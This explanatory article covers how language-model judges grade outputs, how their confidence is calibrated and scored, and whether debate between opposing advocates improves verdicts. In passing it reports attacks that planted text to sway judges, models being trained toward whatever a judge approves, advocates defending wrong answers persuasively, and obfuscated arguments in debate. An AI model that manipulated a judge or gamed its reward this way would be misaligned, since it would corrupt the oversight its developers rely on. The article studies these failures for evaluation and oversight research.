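# Calibrating AI judges and testing their verdicts with opposing advocates

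## What an automated judge does, and what opposing advocates add

An automated judge is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads another model's output and decides whether it is correct, or which of two outputs is better. Developers use these judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because simple programs can't check the answers to many of the questions people ask chatbots. The judge's decision on an item is called its verdict. A judge can also give a confidence, its estimate of the probability that the verdict is right, which tends to be higher than its accuracy justifies. One proposed remedy is to have one model argue for an answer and another argue against it, and have the judge consider both sides before deciding.

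### What the judge reads and returns

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using language models as judges, and the two basic forms it describes are still the ones in use. In pairwise judging, the model receives a question and two answers, writes a short comparison, and then names the better answer or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it receives a question and one answer and returns a score, which in that study ran from 1 to 10. Either form can include a reference solution for the judge to compare against. The pairwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) also asks for a confidence rating. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies judges that write nothing and instead produce a probability for each possible verdict in a single pass through the network.

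The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of models (ten models make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950). Pointwise scoring avoids this but often fails to distinguish between two responses. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five judges with both methods on 403 pairs of responses, each with one response that used a person's history appropriately and one that did not. Pointwise scores favored the better response in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and favored the worse one in about 1%. Pairwise judging picked the better response 89.0% of the time, so it resolved most of the ties correctly but made many more outright mistakes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) warns that a forced choice can overstate the evidence that two answers differ in quality.

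Pairwise judging looks clearly better for ranking models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated how reliably a single judge could rank a set of models if it had unlimited questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pairwise judging reached 0.986, while pointwise scoring against a rubric had ceilings between 0.600 and 0.798. Some jobs still need an absolute score. A teacher who wants to give partial credit for one student's solution, as in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), has nothing to compare it with.

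In pairwise judging, the verdict can depend on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders, and it kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. The usual fix is an order swap, which runs the comparison both ways and counts a win only if the two runs agree.

The harm a wrong verdict does depends on how the verdict is used. Leaderboards such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 rank models on pairwise verdicts over many questions, so scattered errors partly cancel. When developers sample several answers to one question and let a judge pick which to keep, a wrong verdict gives the user the wrong answer. In training, the verdict becomes the reward, so errors affect what the model learns. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that approving a bad answer is the worse error here, because it teaches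 the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. Training also pushes a model towards whatever the judge approves, and some judges are easy to manipulate. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the success rate of attacks that planted text to sway the verdict ranged from 0 to 49% across 14 judges.

Reliable confidence estimates from the judge would help with most of this. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) mention using them to send doubtful cases to a person or a more expensive judge, and to give doubtful verdicts less weight in training.

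### One pair of solutions, three arrangements

Throw a fair die twice. What is the probability of at least one six?

In Solution A, the chance of missing is 5/6 on one throw and 25/36 on both, so the chance of at least one six is 11/36. In Solution B, each throw has a 1/6 chance of a six, the throws are independent, and either will do, so the chances add up to 12/36, or one in three. Solution B is wrong because it counts the double six twice. The reference label, the outcome used to score the verdict, is A. A strong current model would judge this correctly. The problem is small so that every step is easy to check, but it stands in for a long proof or a few hundred lines of code.

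Under answer-only judging, the judge sees only the question and the two solutions, so it has to find the double counting without help. Even a judge that can solve the problem can be misled by the solutions it reads. Zheng and colleagues give an example with a bookshop bill for five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. Asked directly, GPT-4 got the correct total of $280. As a judge, shown wrong answers of $115 and $295, it redid the sum, wrote that 100 + 90 + 90 makes 295, and chose $295. On ten maths questions, each run with the answers in both orders, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference. These results are from 2023 and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but they matter here because an advocate's speech is also text that can mislead a judge.

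Consultancy adds one such speech. A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer with no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced a version of this as a baseline, in which the experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time. Suppose the consultant has to defend Solution B. It can say that the throws cannot influence each other, so nothing needs correcting, and that adding chances is what "or" means in probability. These sound like textbook statements, and the judge hears no other argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) lets the judge question the consultant, but this helps only a judge that knows what to ask. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, in those experiments, the judge agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

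In a debate, a second advocate defends Solution A and can answer the first. Its best reply is that if the chances simply added, six throws would guarantee a six (6/6), yet it's possible to throw a die six times without getting one. The advocate for B then has to explain why its rule works for two throws but fails for six, and there is no good explanation. The judge has to check a flaw that an advocate has pointed out, instead of finding one itself as it had to under answer-only judging.

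### Accuracy, consistency, calibration, discrimination

People call a judge "reliable" and may mean any of these four.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label, so it depends on where the label comes from. Zheng and colleagues used human preferences. GPT-4 agreed with their expert graders on 85% of the comparisons where neither side declared a tie, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves, and this result did much to get model judges accepted. Agreement with human preferences is weaker evidence of correctness, since people can prefer a fluent wrong answer. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses answer pairs with objectively correct labels. To build them, the team took difficult questions with checkable answers in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept those it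 got right only some of the time. Each of the 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model in much the same style, so the judge has to rely mostly on content.

JudgeBench shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as an error. A judge that guessed afresh on every run would score about 25%, while one that guessed once and kept its answer would score 50%, which the benchmark uses as its random-guessing baseline. In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better of two prompts, and o3-mini had the highest score in the comparison, at 80.9%. Judges have improved since. The best open model in *JEV-as-a-Judge* reached 89.0%, but on a pool that mixes JudgeBench with two other sets, so the figures are not directly comparable.

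A judge is consistent on repetition if it returns the same verdict when it sees the same item again. This is easy to measure because it requires no labels, but it is also easy to mistake for accuracy, since a judge with a stable bias can repeat its verdicts too. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the small model LLaMA-3-8B repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time, yet its scores for maths answers had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.026). *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost perfect repetition on JudgeBench for Qwen 3 8B, another small model, but the model changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 2%.

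Repetition figures also differ between studies. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that a Qwen 3 judge gave the same judgment three times running in only 61.3% of cases on MT-bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues. On the same question set, *Reliability without Validity* again found near-perfect repetition for Qwen 3 8B. Consistency probably depends on the prompt and settings as well as the model.

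A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the verdicts it holds at 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, however high or low the numbers are overall. Suppose a judge gets 60 pairs out of 100 right. If it reports 60% confidence on every pair, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which verdicts to recheck. If it reports 99% on every right verdict and 95% on every wrong one, it discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. The second judge is arguably more useful, because anyone who notices the pattern can relabel its numbers, while relabelling a constant 60% would still not separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

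A judge can be accurate without having either property. For example, a judge that is right 95 times in 100 but always reports 60% confidence is accurate and badly calibrated. Radharapu and colleagues found something similar in practice when they compared judges specially trained for the task with the same models without that training. The two groups differed in accuracy but had similar calibration. They also stress that a well-calibrated judge is not necessarily good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, or vice versa.

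### The hope behind debate

Debate before a judge predates the use of models as judges. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate before a human judge as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to assess directly. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. Neither agent has to lie, and both may give the same answer. In the paper's experiments, though, one agent was assigned in advance to be honest and the other to lie. The dice example likewise gives each advocate a side.

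Irving and colleagues' debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question, so the claim is best read as a hypothesis. They support it with a theoretical argument that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited ability can settle far harder problems by watching a debate than by checking a single answer, because the debaters narrow the dispute to one small point that the judge can verify.

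They also ran an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing them, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and 74.4% if not. Neither player could lie about what a pixel looked like. Advocates who argue in words have no such restriction, so the experiment is rather weak evidence about them.

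For the dice problem the hypothesis looks right, because the error has a short refutation that needs no expertise. Other errors may not have one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raised the possibility that misleading arguments let a compelling lie beat the correct answer, and examined the conditions under which debate tracks the truth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a more specific problem, the obfuscated argument. Suppose the double counting were somewhere in a derivation of several hundred steps. The honest advocate might know that the conclusion is false but only be able to guess which step is wrong, so it could not show the judge the error.

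The judge is a weak point too. On JudgeBench, a model's accuracy as a judge stayed close to its accuracy at solving the same problems (56.6% and 54.6% for GPT-4o), and on programming tasks GPT-4o solved 73.8% but judged only 59.5% of the pairs correctly. So checking is not reliably easier than solving, at least for a judge working alone. Advocates are supposed to make checking easier, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate and consultancy led to no detectable difference in accuracy when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Under one of the prompts, debate helped when the judge's belief before reading any argument was correct and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled. That is one judge model, but if the pattern is general, an unchanged average could hide many verdicts that debate made worse.

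This leaves three questions. The first is how to measure a judge's confidence, given that a single number can be well calibrated and still useless. The second is whether opposing advocates improve that confidence or only change it. The third is whether the arguments settle anything or only make each side more certain.

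## Measuring whether a judge's confidence can be trusted

A judge's confidence is a prediction that its verdict will match the reference label. Checking it requires knowing where the label came from. The label is usually a test result, one person's preference, or the share of people who prefer an answer, and "80% confident" means something different in each case.

### What "80% confident" refers to

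The simplest label is a test result, such as whether a program passes its unit tests. About 80 of every 100 verdicts that the judge gives with 80% confidence should agree with the test result.

If the label is one person's preference, 80% confidence means that raters picked at random would agree with about 80 of every 100 verdicts given at that confidence. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), which deals with tasks where people disagree, treats a label as a single sample from a crowd. Disagreement in the crowd limits how accurate a judge can be. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair of answers, no judge can agree with random raters more than 70% of the time on average, but one that always picks the more popular answer and reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

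If the label is a share, 80% confidence means that 80% of people prefer the chosen answer on this pair. That is a stronger claim because it has to hold for each pair, not only on average. Suppose people split 90 to 10 on half of the pairs and evenly on the rest. A judge that always reports 70% will look calibrated against single raters, since it agrees with 90% of them on one half and 50% on the other, which averages to 70%. But it has the share wrong on every pair, an error that can only be detected with several raters per pair.

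A judge can be calibrated against one label and badly miscalibrated against another. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, 70% of people prefer answer A because it is better written, but A fails the test. A judge that gives A a 70% chance in every pair is calibrated to individual preferences. If the label is the majority's choice, A always wins and the judge is underconfident by 30 percentage points. If the label is the test result, the judge is overconfident by 70 points.

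Many datasets keep only the majority's choice. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows how this distorts calibration scores. It uses a dataset of sentence pairs that people tend to disagree about, in which 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. An ideal classifier that reports the exact share of votes for each option had an accuracy of 100%, because its top choice always matched the majority. But its average confidence was only about 75%, which gave it a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model that was right 74% of the time, scored better, with an error of 0.14.

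Baan and colleagues conclude that a classifier's probabilities should match the share of people who chose each answer. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that a share of votes and a probability of being correct are different quantities. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, even though only about 60% of them vote for the right answer. If people share a misconception, the majority can be less likely to be right than its share of the vote suggests. The objection seems correct for questions of fact, but for questions of taste the shares may be the only thing to be right about.

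Vote shares can still work as probabilities of correctness, but someone has to check them against known answers. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) states the condition they must meet. Among all questions where votes split 60, 20, 10 and 10% over four options, the leading option must be correct 60% of the time, the second 20%, and each of the other two 10%.

The measured calibration of real judges also varies with the type of label. Radharapu and colleagues asked judges to state their confidence on one set of pairs with correctness labels and another with human preference labels. Qwen 32B had a calibration error of 0.108 on correctness and 0.194 on preferences, while Llama Scout did worse on correctness (0.160) than on preferences (0.089). The two sets also contained different questions, so the labels may not account for the whole difference, but a calibration figure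 from one kind of label can't be assumed to hold for the other.

### Scoring 100 verdicts

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It assigns 60 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 48 of those are right. It assigns the other 40 a confidence of 0.65, and 24 of those are right. Its overall accuracy is 72%.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the verdicts into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

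ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the total number of verdicts, and bin k contains nₖ verdicts with average confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ. The judge is right on 80% of the verdicts it gives with 0.95 confidence, a gap of 0.15, and on 60% of those it gives with 0.65 confidence, a gap of 0.05. So the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A constant judge that gets the same 72 verdicts right but reports a confidence of 0.72 on every verdict has an ECE of 0, even though its confidence cannot be used to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

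The Brier score takes each verdict separately. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The first judge scores 0.2065, and more than half of that comes from the 12 wrong verdicts it gave with 0.95 confidence. The constant judge scores 0.2016, so the first judge would have done slightly better by reporting 0.72 every time.

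The main attraction of the Brier score is that it is proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*). A judge with an 80% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.16 if it reports 0.80, and a worse score of 0.1825 if it exaggerates to 0.95.

The Brier score also splits into three parts:

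Brier = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

miscalibration = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (cₖ − aₖ)²

discrimination = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (aₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a · (1 − a)

where a is the overall accuracy. Miscalibration is like ECE with squared gaps, and here it is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0145. Discrimination measures how far accuracy in the bins differs from overall accuracy, and it is 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0096. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and it is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. Older work calls the middle part "resolution", but Dimitriadis and colleagues call it discrimination, which avoids confusion with resolving a disagreement.

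This split explains why the constant judge scores better than the first judge. The constant judge has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. The first judge separates better verdicts from worse ones, but its overconfidence raises its Brier score more than this discrimination lowers it. Relabeling its 0.95 as 0.80 and its 0.65 as 0.60 would lower its score to 0.1920, better than the constant judge's.

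The three parts add up exactly here because all the verdicts in a bin have the same confidence. When confidence varies within a bin, the sum is approximate. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes a newer split that doesn't depend on a choice of bins. It gives the same values as the classical split whenever each distinct confidence has its own bin and accuracy never falls as confidence rises, as in this example.

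Log loss is another proper score, and it is much harsher on confident mistakes:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The log loss for a wrong verdict is 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95, 6.9 at 0.999, and infinite at 1. Researchers therefore usually cap confidence just below 1, and the cap can affect the result a lot. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) obtained confidence from Claude Sonnet 4 on JudgeBench in two ways, both with an accuracy of 64.29%. The Brier score was 0.24 and the log loss 0.69 when the model stated its confidence as a number, compared with 0.34 and 6.12 when confidence was the share of ten runs that agreed. All ten runs can easily agree on a wrong verdict, which puts confidence at exactly 1.

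AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ · P(p_right = p_wrong)

Pairing each of the 72 right verdicts with each of the 28 wrong ones gives 2,016 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 768 pairs, and the two tie in 960. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (768 + 480)/2,016, or about 0.62. The constant judge scores 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it cannot be used to detect overconfidence.

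When a judge scores one answer at a time, what AUROC measures depends on which number is used to compute it. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had each judge report the probability that an answer was correct, so a firm rejection was a number near 0. AUROC computed from these probabilities measures how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones. To measure how well the judge separates its own right verdicts from its wrong ones, one would first have to convert each probability into confidence in the verdict, so that a reported 0.1 becomes a rejection with confidence 0.9.

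The risk-coverage curve is closest to how people use confidence in practice. They accept verdicts above some threshold t and send the rest to a person or a better judge:

coverage(t) = share of verdicts with pᵢ ≥ t

risk(t) = share of those verdicts that are wrong

Accepting every verdict gives the first judge a coverage of 100% and a risk of 28%. A confidence threshold of 0.95 lowers coverage to 60% and risk to 20%. A threshold can't separate the constant judge's verdicts, because they all have the same confidence, and if 60 of them were kept at random, the expected share of wrong verdicts would still be 28%.

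| | First judge | Always 0.72 | First judge, relabeled 0.80 and 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| ECE | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2065 | 0.2016 | 0.1920 |
| Log loss | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.569 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Risk at 60% coverage | 20% | 28% | 20% |

The scores in the last column are too favorable because the new labels were fitted and scored on the same verdicts. A fair test would fit the labels on other examples.

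### What pairwise judging adds

A judge that compares answers has to give consistent probabilities, and anyone can check this without reference labels. The simplest check is to show the judge the same two answers in both orders. If answer A has a 70% chance of beating B, then B has a 30% chance of beating A, whichever the judge reads first. So the probability that A wins when A comes first and the probability that B wins when B comes first must sum to 1. A judge that gives 0.9 to whichever answer it reads first produces a sum of 1.8.

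Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, average the two orders to remove this bias:

p′(A beats B) = ½ · [p(A beats B, A first) + 1 − p(B beats A, B first)]

For the judge above, this gives ½ · (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5. The averaged probabilities always sum to 1, but they can still be wrong. A judge that detects no difference and reports 0.5 in both orders also averages 0.5, so the average hides the first judge's bias, which is a reason to record the original sums.

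Swapping the order of the answers can also create a mismatch between the confidence and the label. JudgeBench's rule scores the verdicts from both orders together, while a stated confidence normally refers to one order. Tian and colleagues report that Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20.29% of JudgeBench pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing on one order, and they do not explain why. If they followed the benchmark's rule, part of the overconfidence they report may come from comparing confidence in one verdict with a label that depends on two.

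With three answers, a judge can also be inconsistent by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. At least one verdict in this cycle must be wrong, but the probabilities behind the verdicts may still be coherent. In any ranking without ties, either one or two of the three statements are true, so their probabilities must sum to between 1 and 2. Three probabilities of 0.6 are coherent because they sum to 1.8, but three of 0.8 are not, because they sum to 2.4.

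Most ranking methods assume something stricter, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer i a quality score sᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Under this model, odds multiply. If A beats B with probability 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1), and B beats C with the same probability, then A must beat C with odds of 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. A judge that reports 0.70 for A over C is inconsistent with the model, even though its preferences don't form a cycle.

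Qian and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in eight small open models, which compared summaries of news articles and replies in dialogues. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model to each judge's probabilities, and again to its verdicts alone. If the probabilities were consistent, both fits would rank the answers identically, but the rankings often differed. When Qwen2.5-7B judged the coherence of summaries, the ranking from verdicts alone matched human ratings better than the ranking from probabilities, with a correlation of 0.514 compared with 0.448.

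They also counted how many sets of three answers formed a cycle. The average rate was 0.44 when the judge was asked which dialogue reply was more engaging. Random choices would give 0.25, and with six replies per dialogue the rate cannot exceed 0.40 if each pair has a single winner. So the figure probably also includes pairs where the judge preferred whichever reply came first. *TrustJudge* (2025) traces cycles to ambiguous tie verdicts.

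To combine several judges, Qian and colleagues propose BT-sigma, which adds one number σₖ for each judge k:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)

For a quality gap of 2, a judge with σₖ = 1 should report a probability of 0.88 and one with σₖ = 4 only 0.62. The method estimates the quality scores and σ values together from the comparisons, without human labels, and gives judges with a large σ less influence on the ranking. Judges with fewer cycles received smaller σ values, with a correlation above 0.9 on both datasets. Across all eight judges, the correlation with human ratings on summaries was 0.452 for plain averaging, 0.494 for Bradley-Terry on probabilities and 0.505 for BT-sigma. On dialogues the figures were 0.546, 0.585 and 0.599.

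So most of the improvement came from fitting any ranking model, and BT-sigma added about one point. BT-sigma also needs the judge's internal token probabilities, which many commercial models do not expose. Its more basic limit is that it measures consistency rather than correctness. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the judges consistently prefer longer answers, it is impossible to tell them from judges who are right using the comparisons alone.

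The rule for counting ties can change a judge's measured accuracy a lot. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalyzed a public sample in which GPT-4.1-nano scored answers and GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. In 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, the judge gave both answers the same score 23 times. It picked the right answer in 22 of the other 26 pairs, an accuracy of 84.6%. If ties count as half right, accuracy falls to 68.4%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first would not know that the judge failed to choose in almost half of the pairs.

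Sood also gives a result that makes calibrated comparisons useful even when single verdicts are unreliable. Let Y be 1 if model A's answer beats model B's according to the reference, 0 if it loses, and ½ for a tie. The true win rate is the average of Y over all prompts. Let Z be whatever signal the judge gives, and let m(z) be the average of Y among comparisons where the signal is z, which is what a calibrated probability means. Then

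E[m(Z)] = E[E(Y | Z)] = E[Y]

Averaging a judge's calibrated probabilities recovers the true win rate. Suppose a judge compares A and B on 1,000 prompts. It strongly favors A on 500, of which A wins 80%; slightly favors A on 300, of which A wins 55%; and favors B on 200, of which A wins 30%. Calibrated probabilities match these rates, so their average is (400 + 165 + 60)/1,000, or 62.5%, which is A's true win rate. Counting verdicts would give A 80%, because the judge favors A on 800 prompts.

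In practice someone has to estimate m from a labeled sample, and the result holds only if that estimate is also right for the new prompts. Sood warns that error bars computed as if the estimate were exact will be too narrow. He also suggests a symmetric form, m(z) = 1/(1 + e^−βz), so that A's win rate and B's always sum to 1. A judge that reported 62.5% on every prompt would also recover the win rate, so a correct win rate isn't evidence that the judge can tell which answer is better on a given prompt.

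### How the measurement goes wrong

Small bins produce calibration error by chance. Afrin and Shihab had 24 test items per task, which they sorted into four bins of six. A judge that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but in a bin of six it can get five right (83%) or four (67%), never 80%. The gap averages 0.13, so this judge would look worse than the overconfident one in the example above (ECE 0.11). With 100 verdicts per bin, the average gap is about 0.03. Afrin and Shihab therefore interpret their binned figures only in aggregate and rely mainly on the Brier score and log loss.

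Using fewer, wider bins causes the opposite problem, because overconfident and underconfident scores in the same bin cancel out. Afrin and Shihab construct a case where half the scores are 0.25 and half are 0.75, but answers scored 0.25 are correct 75% of the time and answers scored 0.75 are correct 25% of the time. The average score and average accuracy are both 0.5, so one bin covering all the scores gives an error of 0, while the true error is 0.5.

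Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, avoid arbitrary bins by fitting a curve of accuracy against confidence that can never fall as confidence rises. Radharapu and colleagues use the Kuiper statistic, which also needs no bins. They sort the verdicts by confidence, keep a running total of the gaps between outcome and confidence, and measure the distance between the total's highest and lowest points. They give more weight to high-confidence verdicts because people tend to accept those without checking.

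Almost any judge looks calibrated on a set where one outcome dominates. If 95% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves all of them with 95% confidence has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.0475, far below the scores in the example, without checking anything. Easy questions have a similar effect, because nearly all verdicts are right. Radharapu and colleagues found that J1 Llama 8B, a small model trained for judging, had an ECE of 0.263 on JudgeBench but 0.007 on the easier RewardBench. They attribute this kind of difference to accuracy, because a judge whose confidence is always near 100% is close to calibrated when it is nearly always right. Comparing the Brier score with the uncertainty term guards against this, since that term is the score a constant judge would get on the same verdicts.

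Repeated judgments of one item are not independent evidence. Suppose a judge evaluates 100 items ten times each, gives the same verdict on each item every time, and is 72% accurate. Treating these as 1,000 separate verdicts gives a margin of error of about ±3 points, but there are only 100 separate results, so the margin should be about ±9. For the same reason, two verdicts on the same pair of answers shown in opposite orders count as one item. Sood paired 480 answers in every possible way and got 111,400 usable comparisons, but warns that they overlap too heavily for standard error bars.

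The safest way to compute an interval is to resample whole items, together with all their verdicts, and to resample judges and tasks as well if they repeat. Afrin and Shihab did this for 448 results from eight judges and eight tasks. One correlation of 0.25 had an interval from −0.09 to 0.55. Treating the 448 results as independent would have given an interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.33 and led to a much firmer conclusion than the data support.

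Afrin and Shihab describe calibration as a property of a judge on a particular distribution of tasks, so even a careful measurement applies only to the kind of questions in the test. A figure measured on maths problems, for example, can't be assumed to hold for summaries.

### The minimum to report

A reader who wants to decide whether to trust a judge's confidence needs at least the following:

- the source of the reference label, with the number of raters per item if people supplied it
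- the number of separate items and the number of verdicts on each
- accuracy, next to the score of a judge that always gives the same answer
- the Brier score with its three parts (the uncertainty part doubles as the constant-confidence baseline)
- ECE, with the bins and the number of verdicts in each
- AUROC, and the risk at one or two levels of coverage that someone might really use
- log loss, if confident mistakes are especially costly, along with the cap on confidence
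- for pairwise judging, how often the verdict changes with the order, how far the two probabilities are from summing to 1, the share of ties and the rule for counting them, and the share of cycles if the judge compares three or more answers
- intervals from resampling whole items, for every figure that supports a conclusion

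## Getting a confidence number from a judge

Judges usually return a verdict without a confidence number, so the user has to ask for one or infer it, for example from the judge's internal probabilities or from how often it repeats a verdict. The choice of method depends mainly on how much access the user has to the model. Anyone who can send a prompt can ask for a number, but some of the better methods use the model's internals, which the companies behind the strongest models rarely expose.

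### Asking the judge

Asking the judge for a confidence number along with its verdict takes the least compute. Tian and colleagues asked for the better answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and an explanation, in that order. One can also ask for the probability that answer A is better.

The confidence a judge states is usually too high. Across the 14 judges that Tian and colleagues tested on JudgeBench, calibration error ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-235B to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4.1 gave 38% of its verdicts a confidence within ten points of either end of the scale (presumably almost all at the top), and 83% of those were right. Llama-3.3-70B did so for 43%, and only 54% of those were right. JudgeBench scores both orders together, which may exaggerate the problem, but Radharapu and colleagues also found that stated confidence was generally too high there, with errors from 0.11 to 0.26 across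 eight judges.

These judges date from 2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) is more recent and tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two got better Brier scores than the person who took the same test, but several did worse than random guessing with suitably low confidence. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped. Newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. This is indirect evidence about judges, because the models were answering questions rather than judging answers.

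The number also depends on how the prompt asks for it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared differently worded requests, some using a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 10, and found that stated confidence changed with the request, though less in larger models. A calibration figure measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

A model may state a sensible confidence and then not act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models kept answering almost everything. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 0.51, yet with penalties of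 10 or more its choices matched the rule only 19% of the time. Applying the rule to its stated confidence from outside the model would have removed nearly all of its losses, mostly by declining to answer. So it seems safer to have ordinary code compare a judge's confidence with a threshold than to tell the judge to pass on doubtful cases.

### Reading the probability of the verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. If the verdict is the single token "A" or "B", with logits l_A and l_B, the probability of A is

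P(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B))

and the confidence is the larger of P(A) and P(B). A gap of 1 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.73, and a gap of 7 gives 0.999. Reading these probabilities costs almost nothing, but the provider has to reveal them. As of March 2026, according to Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, Anthropic did not do so for any Claude model, and OpenAI hid them for its reasoning models whenever reasoning was switched on.

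*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* includes a direct comparison on 490 pairs of answers. The table shows the results in five bins.

| Range of P(A) | Average stated P(A) | A won | Average token P(A) | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
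| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages count every bin equally, regardless of how many pairs it holds. Most token probabilities fell in the two outer bins, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting by size would probably have made their average gap larger. In the middle bins for stated probabilities, A won less often at 0.69 than at 0.43. Landesberg, who ran the comparison, suggests that a judge told to output only a letter assigns one letter a very high probability even when the verdict is wrong, and that asking for a probability makes it take its uncertainty into account.

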